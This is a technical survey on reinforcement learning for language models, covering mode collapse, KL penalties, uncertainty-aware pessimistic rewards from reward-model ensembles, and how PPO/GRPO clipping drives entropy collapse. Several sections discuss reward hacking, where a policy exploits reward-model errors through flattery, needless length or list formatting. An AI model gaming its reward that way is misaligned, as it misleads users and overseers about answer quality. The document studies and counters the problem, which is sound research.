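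Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem lies in maximizing expected reward, whatever the penalty. A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Under plain gradient ascent, the logit of answer i rises at the rate

p_i × (r_i − mean reward).

The factor p_i appears because the model samples common answers more often, so they receive more updates. If two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one therefore gains more probability. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the model inevitably collapses onto one answer, whatever the exploration method, optimization algorithm or regularization.

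The feedback loop is real, but the conclusion is too strong. Consider a prompt with two right answers and one wrong one, with rewards of 1 and 0. A right answer's reward exceeds the mean reward by the probability of the wrong answer, so the drift slows as the wrong answer becomes rarer. If the model starts at 50% accuracy, with one right answer twice as likely as the other, solving the equations gives a ratio between the two of 3.7 to 1 at 90% accuracy, 9.7 to 1 at 99% and 28 to 1 at 99.9%. After that, each tenfold cut in errors roughly triples the ratio but takes about ten times as long as the one before. This loss of variety is serious and in theory never stops, but it is much slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe.

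The drift also depends on the optimization algorithm. The natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of the change in logits, removes the factor p_i. The ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers then stays the same.

Random sampling can also narrow a policy. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that under a simple policy gradient with no baseline, a model that no longer makes errors still moves away from an even spread over correct steps, on average. Training raises the probability of each correct answer the model samples, so answers sampled more often by chance become more likely than the others. GRPO avoids this at perfect accuracy, because a group with equal rewards produces no update.

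A KL penalty changes the objective, so the argument about pure expected reward no longer determines where training ends. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best penalized policy does too, so it can't collapse completely onto one answer. This guarantee is weak in practice, because a probability of two in 100 million would satisfy it. For equally good answers, though, the penalty does pull the policy back towards the reference model's ratio, but only weakly when β is small. If two answers start at 2 to 1 and drift to 10 to 1, the penalty favours the rarer one by β log 5, which is 0.0016 points of reward at β = 0.001. A run can collapse long before such a small correction has any effect, which may explain the runs that produced only ones or only twos.

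Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the probability of its outcome, which cancels the factor p_i. They estimate that probability from how often the outcome appears in the group of sampled answers, with a floor to prevent extreme weights. Without a KL term, training then converges to a policy in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The three answers would get probabilities of about 33%, 33% and 34%. With pass/fail rewards, all correct outcomes become equally likely. When rewards are graded, the method can lower the average reward. Outcomes scoring 10, 6 and 1 would get probabilities of 59%, 35% and 6%, for a mean reward of about 8.1, whereas always choosing the best outcome would earn 10.

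They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3 on it, with a KL penalty in every run. The table gives the share of all valid solutions that the trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

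These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method well because a program can tell whether two solutions are the same, which makes outcomes easy to count. In a group of 16 essays, every text would be different and have a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling would do nothing unless someone first sorted the essays into kinds. The results also depend on the settings. Coverage on causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and the floor, and was lowest for groups of four. The comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't show how many solutions the starting model would have found.

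Sinha and colleagues also used the two molecule tasks from the MARA experiments and again reported large gains. But on the harder task at the lower threshold, their baseline found 1 molecule, while GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline of the same name found 5,433. The two sets of results therefore can't show which correction works better.

### When the penalty preserves variety

Wang and colleagues argue for the penalty. They trained a one-layer model to find paths through a network of 100 points, where many pairs have several valid routes. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different correct routes it produced in 100 attempts fell until it gave only one per pair. As variety ran out, further training made it worse on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept producing many routes, and a larger β increased variety but lowered training accuracy.

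This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' mathematics. They find the penalized policy too narrow compared with one that uses all good answers equally, while Wang and colleagues find it more varied than the policy that training produces without a penalty.

How much the penalty limits accuracy depends on the reference model. With pass/fail rewards, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time could reach 99.6% accuracy, but one that it solves one time in a million could reach only about 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that the penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable but obstructs learning when it is weak.

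Evidence from larger models is less favourable to the standard penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. With or without a reverse KL penalty, pass@k fell significantly below the starting model's. The trained models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. On tasks unlike the training data, reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

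Li and colleagues instead use the divergence as a form of rehearsal. Before training, they sample answers from the starting model and separate the prompts it nearly always gets right from the harder ones. On the easy prompts, they train the model to stay close to its original answers, using either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. They drop the penalty on the hard prompts. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. But the method changes both the divergence and which prompts it applies to, so the gain doesn't contradict the finding that a forward KL penalty on every prompt can also produce a narrow policy.

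*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which works on groups of sampled answers. It computes a target share for each answer in proportion to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature setting, and penalizes the squared difference between these targets and the policy's relative preferences. The squared error is meant to imitate forward KL and is more stable. On text-based optimization puzzles such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% under GRPO to 43.9%. This supports maintaining several candidate solutions during training, though the study's score doesn't measure how varied the solutions are.

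Another option is to keep the penalty but change the reference model. *SAGE* adjusts the reference distribution where the model is uncertain, so that less common lines of reasoning become easier to reach. It keeps the penalty because removing it can let the model exploit flaws in the reward.

### How much current training still uses the penalty

The penalty remains standard in RLHF, where it limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Its use varies in RLVR. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO and the DeepSeek-R1 recipe as including it. DAPO, another open recipe, leaves it out to give the model more room to explore and to save memory. Prime-RL, a widely used training library, appears to have removed its KL term.

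Shah and colleagues' experiments help explain why. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, larger β gave lower scores, and on a code reasoning task the model with no penalty did best. The penalty was useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that slightly older versions of itself produced. A β of only 0.005 stabilized some of those runs that were unstable without the penalty. Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy can also close that gap.

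Even when a recipe includes the penalty, it may not compute the one in the formulas above. Trainers estimate the divergence from the tokens that the model sampled. Let s be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. One common estimate is −log s, and another is s − 1 − log s. Both give the right divergence on average, but they can give the wrong gradient:

- Subtracting −log s from the reward gives the correct gradient for reverse KL.
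- Adding −log s directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty contributes only noise.
- Subtracting s − 1 − log s from the reward made training collapse in Shah and colleagues' experiments.
- Adding s − 1 − log s to the loss, as GRPO does, acts like a forward KL penalty on each token.

Studies that attribute GRPO's loss of variety to reverse KL may therefore have tested something closer to forward KL. In Shah and colleagues' comparison of the two stable versions, the correct reverse KL gradient gave better scores on every task. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. The correct gradient also left the policy with lower entropy, so its answers were more predictable.

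## What happens when training marks down answers the reward model is unsure about?

Lowering uncertain rewards makes it harder for a policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and it improved answers in several experiments. But it also penalizes unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad, and it does nothing about mistakes that every reward model in a group shares.

The penalty also doesn't make a policy averse to variance in the strict sense. If every reward model gives the gamble's good outcomes 10 and its bad ones 1, there is no disagreement to penalize, and the policy still takes the gamble.

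### How a policy finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. An answer can therefore score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The reward model then overrates the top-scoring answer by 1.8 points on average, or by 3.2 points if there are 1,000 answers.

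The result is reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while answer quality stalls or falls. Hahami and colleagues list flattery and needless length among its common forms.

The KL penalty limits the damage, but less so as its coefficient β falls. Under the best penalized policy, overrating an answer by 0.5 points multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward exactly in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), and it depends on the same exponential. They also note that a reward model can fit human choices perfectly and still have very large errors, because the choices show which answer people preferred but not by how much.

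Pessimism is the usual way to discourage a language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. When a reward estimate is uncertain, the trainer uses a number below the best guess, so the language model gains less reward from exploiting those errors.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Most work estimates a reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. The models tend to agree on answers like those in the training data and to disagree on others. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings and compared their scores on a scale of 1 to 20. For the answers people had preferred, the variance across the ten models averaged 4.2 on ordinary chat prompts and 4.7 on reasoning prompts.

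Much of this disagreement is harmless. One reward model may score every answer to a prompt three points higher than another, which doesn't change the predicted choices. When Banerjee and colleagues measured the variance of the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, the average fell to 2.4 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. Constant offsets can still ruin some ways of combining an ensemble. If one member scores everything lower than the rest, for example, the ensemble's minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two rewards in every comparison close to zero.

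Ensembles also take extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to look for cheaper estimates. One option is a Bayesian last layer. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Instead of fixing the weights, the method keeps a probability distribution over them, and the variance of the reward is then

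zᵀ H⁻¹ z,

where the matrix H records how the two answers differed in each training comparison. The variance is large when z points in a direction that few comparisons covered.

A reward model can also output a distribution of rewards, such as a mean and a variance. The spread of this distribution often measures how much people disagree about an answer, which more data would not change. By contrast, the Bayesian approach captures uncertainty in the reward model's weights, according to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026).

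*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian last layer, across several datasets and model sizes. No method was best in every case. Methods that keep the underlying network fixed did much better when that network had already been tuned as a reward model. The paper compared the quality of the uncertainty estimates but didn't test policies trained with them.

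### Three rules from one formula

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine an ensemble's scores into one reward. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 9 and the other two score it 2.

- The mean is 7.6.
- The worst case is 2.
- The mean minus λ times the variance is 7.6 − 7.84λ, or about 3.7 at λ = 0.5.

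A few reward models in an ensemble that score an answer far too high can still pull up the mean, so the mean is not a pessimistic estimate. Using the worst case discards every score except the lowest.

Hahami and colleagues obtain all three rules from a single problem. Let p be the distribution of rewards that one answer might deserve, as estimated by an ensemble or a Bayesian layer. An imaginary opponent replaces p with another distribution q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays τ times the KL divergence between them:

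min over q of { E_q[r] + τ KL(q ‖ p) }.

The algebra that gave the best policy under the KL penalty also solves this problem, with the sign of the reward reversed. The opponent picks a q proportional to p(r) exp(−r/τ), and the pessimistic reward is

−τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

This is the entropic value with ρ = −1/τ, taken over the possible rewards of one answer instead of over the policy's different answers. It therefore tends to the mean as τ grows and to the worst case as τ approaches 0. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/τ)] = exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and the pessimistic reward is exactly

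μ − σ²/(2τ).

That is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2τ). The table applies it to two answers.

| Answer | Mean | Variance | Reward at τ = 1 | Reward at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B | 7 | 0.5 | 6.75 | 6.94 |

B overtakes A when τ falls below 1.75.

The variance rule can penalize an answer too much when the scores are not Gaussian. At λ = 1, the answer with eight nines and two twos gets −0.24, which is lower than any reward model scored it. The exact formula with the matching τ of 0.5 gives 2.8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few outliers can dominate the exact formula. But even the variance is hard to estimate from a few members, and with five its typical error is about 71%. At τ = 1, the penalty on answer A would then be 2 give or take 1.4, and an error of that size is enough to put A back ahead of B.

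The robustness parameter τ sets how much to distrust a score, while the KL strength β sets how far the policy may move from the reference model. Hahami and colleagues write both as β and set them equal for simplicity, though they say the two can differ. Setting them equal would be drastic at the weak KL penalties in common use. At β = 0.01 it gives λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 at that KL strength.

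The penalty on uncertain answers comes from the decision to guard against errors, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an opponent, by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertain reward. In this version the penalty changes sign, so uncertain answers get a bonus.

Even so, a trainer who cares only about average quality has a reason to distrust answer A's higher score. Suppose the true quality of answers to this prompt averages 6 with a variance of 1, and A's score of 8 and B's score of 7 contain independent errors with variances of 4 and 0.5. If true quality and the errors are Gaussian, the best estimate of quality is 6 + 2 × 1/(1 + 4) = 6.4 for A and 6 + 1 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 6.67 for B, so B is the better choice on average. But this correction moves uncertain scores towards the average, so it would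 raise an uncertain score of 4, whereas pessimism would lower it.

### What ensembles caught and what they missed

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, and in one version of the experiment they reversed a quarter of those preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then optimized the answers of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with best-of-N selection and with PPO. Best-of-N selection samples N answers, here up to 12,500, and returns the one with the highest reward. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself.

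In best-of-N selection, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model's by up to about 30% with clean preferences and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy preferences, the gold reward still fell at large N under the mean rule, but not under the worst-case and variance rules.

Under PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it, which did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing reward hacking took a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward. In this case, pessimism about the reward gave better answers than holding the policy closer to its starting point. When the policy trained on the mean of noisy reward models, it also moved towards answers on which those models disagreed. Disagreement within the ensemble rose about 2.5-fold, compared with only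 about 20% with the variance penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five small language models from scratch with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to judge how often the best-of-N answer beat one from the starting model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with separately pretrained members. Using the ensemble's average score usually worked as well as any other way of combining scores, and using the lowest score worked worse overall. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging out individual mistakes rather than from pessimism.

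Averaging over a larger ensemble of reward models reduces chance error but can't remove a mistake that all the members share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the ensemble grows, the result approaches that of training on the average of all such reward models, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. Going from five members to twenty therefore halves the part of the loss that comes from chance.

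Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared biases. When they trained an assistant with an ensemble of reward models, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When they rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models favoured these changes, so a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where optimization tends to take the policy.

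### Dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it

Banerjee and colleagues instead measure risk, which they define as the probability that training leaves the policy no better than the reference model in true reward. In their first example, a policy chooses among three answers, and the worst answer has the most uncertain score. When the policy started with equal probabilities for all three, training on the scores alone left it below its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% when training also took the variances into account. They built this example to show the problem, and the gain was smaller in more general simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible answers, where risk fell from 16–19% to 5–7%.

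Their method divides by the variance. Each answer gets the weight

(reward − c) / σ²,

where c is the average reward for the prompt, with more weight on the more certain scores. Add to answers A and B an answer C with a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5. Then c is about 6.1, and the weights are 0.47 for A, 1.76 for B and −2.24 for C. B gets almost four times as strong a push as A despite its lower score. An uncertain answer with a low score also gets a weaker push downwards, so uncertain answers tend to stay closer to their reference probability. Subtracting the variance would instead push them all down.

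In the simulations, dividing rewards by their variance worked better than subtracting the variance. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance left risk at 17–20%, about the same as with no penalty, and subtracting the full variance raised it to 20–33%. Banerjee and colleagues prove that division minimizes risk when errors are Gaussian and steps are small enough. With larger steps the guarantee fails, and division occasionally did worse than ignoring uncertainty.

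They also trained language models with PPO and an ensemble of 20 reward models. They treated a separate reward model, fitted to human preferences, as the true reward. The table gives the risk for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, at three limits on how far the policy could move.

| Training signal | Tight limit (0.5) | Middle limit (2) | Loose limit (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble reward | 28% | 47% | 64% |
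| Reward minus 0.1 × variance | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| Reward divided by variance | 7% | 6% | 5% |

The gains were smaller for Pythia-1.4B, where division lowered risk from 38% to 25% at the loose limit and made almost no difference at the tighter ones. The weak results for subtraction don't directly contradict Coste and colleagues, who measured average gold reward rather than risk. Tiny and large improvements count the same toward risk, so a cautious method can have very low risk and still give up much of the possible gain.

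*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also uses uncertainty to reweight the training signal, in this case the scores GRPO assigns within each group of answers. It calibrates the uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets margins of error from a model's mistakes on held-out data. On three preference datasets, the method reduced reward hacking and improved answers compared with standard GRPO.

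### Choosing the most familiar of 512 answers

A trainer can also estimate how unfamiliar an answer is without comparing reward models. Yu, Wu and Block do this for best-of-N selection in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike these, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that adds a bonus to the reward for the same kind of error, to encourage exploration.

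They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder collections, MATH-500 and some difficult BigBench tasks. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B when each rule was used to choose among 512 answers.

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
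| BigBench | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, selection by reward alone peaked at 79.3% and then got worse as N grew. The penalty prevented most of that decline and also improved on the peak.

The last column shows how much of the benefit came from familiarity. On the two harder tests, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer had also ignored the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. Familiarity is a sensible guide for school mathematics, where correct solutions usually look alike, but it would be a poor guide for choosing an original story.

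The penalty also depends on the predictor being accurate for familiar answers but not for unusual ones. More powerful predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but led to lower final accuracy, because they predicted unusual answers well too. With a powerful predictor, a low prediction error may not mean that the answer is familiar.

### When a good answer is unfamiliar

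None of these uncertainty estimates distinguish unfamiliar answers that are bad from those that are just unusual. In the formula for the Bayesian last layer, H depends on how the two answers in each comparison differed, and reversing every human choice would leave the variance zᵀ H⁻¹ z unchanged. The variance measures how much evidence exists about answers of this kind, not whether that evidence favours them.

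Suppose a reward model gives a story with a familiar plot a mean reward of 7 and a variance of 0.2, and one with a new plot a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 2. With no pessimism and a KL strength of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the new plot over the familiar one by exp(5), or 148. With τ = 1, subtracting half the variance lowers the rewards to 6.9 and 6.5, and the policy multiplies the odds by exp(−4), or 0.018. The penalty is the same whether the reward model overrated the new plot, in which case it prevents reward hacking, or readers would in fact have given the new plot 7.5, in which case it nearly eliminates the better story.

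Poor calibration makes such errors more likely. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, which discards information about confidence. Training will penalize new plots too much if the ensemble overestimates its uncertainty about them, and long lists too little if it underestimates its uncertainty about those.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that too much pessimism makes training miss good policies. They build pessimism into the reward model by repeatedly selecting the answers it scores highest, then training it to lower those scores relative to the reference model's answers while still predicting human choices. In best-of-N selection on a summarization task, this raised the share of the model's summaries that beat human ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy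 trained on the adjusted reward with no KL penalty still performed well despite moving far from the original data, so distance from that data does not by itself indicate low quality.

The experiments provide much less evidence about variety. The main measure was gold reward for Coste and colleagues, wins against the starting model for Eisenstein and colleagues, risk for Banerjee and colleagues, and accuracy for Yu and colleagues. None of these would detect a loss of novelty if the remaining answers were good. The measured harms of pessimism were to quality. The worst-case rule did worse than the mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, and a strong variance penalty raised risk in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations. The mathematics makes it plausible that pessimism removes good unusual answers, but these experiments did not test that prediction.

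Training without pessimism has drawbacks too. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 8 points from its peak, and Qwen2.5-7B had a 64% risk of ending up no better than it started. Reward hacking can also reduce variety, as when half of an assistant's answers turned into lists. A fair test of pessimism would therefore compare the unusual good answers it removes with those that reward hacking removes. Pessimism should do better in this comparison as optimization gets stronger, because stronger optimization finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

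Collecting more human judgments avoids part of this trade-off. *RewardUQ* notes that uncertainty estimates can also direct annotators to the comparisons the reward model would learn most from. If readers confirm that the new plot deserves 7.5, the variance of its score falls and the penalty shrinks.

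## Do cautious update steps narrow what a model says?

Cautious update steps can narrow a model's answers. The usual limit on updates lets likely tokens gain far more probability in one round of training than rare ones, so good but unusual answers take longer to become common. This narrowing does not come from a penalty on variance in reward. Removing the limit altogether can make training break down.

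### Why trainers limit each update

Sampling answers is expensive, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. The *DAPO* (2025) recipe, for example, samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and then makes 16 updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. To correct for this, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio

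w = π(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is the policy that sampled the batch. This ratio can become very large for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its next gradient counts 100 times as much as before. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, identify such ratios as a cause of exploding gradients.

PPO limits the problem by maximizing, for each token,

min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

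A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The clip function replaces any value of w outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and ε is usually 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective rises with w up to 1.2 and is then flat, so the gradient is zero above 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once w falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, if w is above 1.2 for a token with a negative advantage, w × A is the smaller term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

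PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then applies PPO's clipping to each token. If one of eight answers is correct, each of its tokens gets an advantage of 2.65, and each token in the other seven gets −0.38.

### Rare tokens reach the limit first

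The limit is a percentage of the old probability, so it allows rare tokens only a small absolute increase. The table shows where the incentive to raise a token's probability stops.

| Starting probability | Limit at ε = 0.2 | Limit at ε = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.768 |
| 0.9 | none | none |

The upper limit has no effect on a token that starts at a probability of 0.9, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. In DAPO's training runs, the tokens that hit the limit had an average probability below 0.2.

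Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability past the limit, but the probability can still go past it. One large step can overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens change the same parameters. The limit also moves, because the next batch starts from the new probabilities. If every round stopped exactly at the limit, a token would need 23 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.6 at ε = 0.2, and 17 rounds at ε = 0.28. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 would take three rounds at ε = 0.2.

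Those counts assume the token appears in every batch. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 answers includes it only 15% of the time. If its probability falls to 0.01%, that drops to 0.16%. Slow learning can therefore cause the model to lose a rare good answer permanently, if common answers crowd it out before training has sampled it often enough.

### Is this a preference against variance?

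Suppose the first token of a reply commits the model to either the steady strategy or the gamble. Replies that score 10 push the probability of the gamble's token up, and replies that score 1 push it down. Once that probability is more than 20% above its value at the start of the round, replies that score 10 have no further effect, but replies that score 1 still push it down. A strategy that always scored 7.3 would get no push at that point, so within a round, clipping restrains the gamble slightly more than a safe strategy with the same mean. But the next round starts from the new probability, and the average gradient still raises the gamble's probability, so training still ends with a policy that always gambles, though it takes longer to get there.

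*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that clipping narrows answers for another reason. The study trained models with random rewards, so no answer had a better or more predictable reward than another. The models' entropy still fell when both clip limits were 0.2. The upper limit reduces entropy by stopping the probability of rare tokens from rising, while the lower limit increases entropy by stopping it from falling towards zero. Entropy fell overall because the upper limit had the larger effect.

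Whether clipping updates narrows what a language model says depends on how uneven the model's token probabilities already are. In one model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When training started from random weights, where all tokens are about equally likely, entropy stayed roughly constant. Clipping therefore favours outputs that are already common, regardless of how much their rewards vary.

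### Entropy collapse

If a model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056. During reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, average entropy often falls steeply in the early steps, which researchers call entropy collapse. In DAPO's first runs, the answers sampled for some questions became nearly identical to each other.

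Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve to many such runs:

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. According to this curve, a model improves by using up its entropy, and its performance can't exceed b − a, the value at H = 0. If entropy starts at 0.6, the model has made 57% of its possible gain by the time entropy reaches 0.3.

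They also explain the fall. To a first approximation, the change in entropy in one step is proportional to

−Cov(log π, A),

the negative covariance between a token's log probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that earn above-average rewards are already likely, and rises when they are rare. The covariance was positive for most of training. Reward itself therefore reduces entropy, even without clipping. Park and colleagues confirmed this with real rewards, where entropy fell even after they removed the upper limit.

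The curve describes runs without entropy control, and it doesn't prove that low entropy stops a model from improving, since a model that has learned the right method should be more certain about it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their ranking by final score did not match their ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method on that test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, also describes runs in which low entropy was "productive sharpening".

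He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that reusing each batch for more updates sped up entropy collapse and generally lowered test scores. With only one update per batch, w is always 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. Entropy fell more slowly in that setup than in any of their runs with several updates, including those with a higher upper clipping limit.

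### Giving rare tokens more room

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change called clip-higher. The full recipe raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30% to 50%. But when the developers added its techniques one at a time, clip-higher raised accuracy only from 36% to 38%.

Park and colleagues tested a more extreme change on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by removing the upper limit. Across four mathematics tests, this raised average pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% but left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.0% and 38.2%. The limit had therefore reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 32 attempts, a loss that average accuracy did not show. The gain in pass@32 was about twice the standard deviation across three runs, but on MATH-500 that standard deviation rose from 1.2 to 11.3 points without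 the limit, which suggests that at least one run went badly.

Cui and colleagues target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small share of them, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, gives these average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
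| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Neither method guarantees a stable run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit. Almost all of them failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from.

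Three proposals from 2026 take different approaches. UP, Fan and colleagues' method, removes the upper limit for correct answers and keeps clipping for wrong ones. It divides each token's probability by a copy of itself that the trainer treats as a constant, so the ratio is always 1 and its gradient is the ordinary ∇ log π. This avoids very large ratios, but it also means that after the first update UP trains on an older policy's answers without correcting for the difference.

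*Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called UEC-RL. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, UEC-RL samples a larger group of answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. It keeps the successful answers and trains on them again later, which brings entropy back down.

*EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) weakens the KL penalty when the model is failing and selects more of the questions that the model solves about half the time. It does not change clipping. The table gives average accuracy for single answers.

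| Method | Model | Tests | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP | Qwen3-8B | 5 mathematics tests | 55.8% (GRPO) | 61.3% |
| UP | Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | 47.7% (DAPO) | 51.2% |
| UEC-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 text tests | 50.3% (GRPO) | 53.6% |
| UEC-RL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 text tests | 45.2% (GRPO) | 46.6% |
| EXPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 6 mathematics tests | 59.0% (GRPO) | 60.1% |
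| EXPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 mathematics tests | 43.1% (GRPO) | 43.5% |

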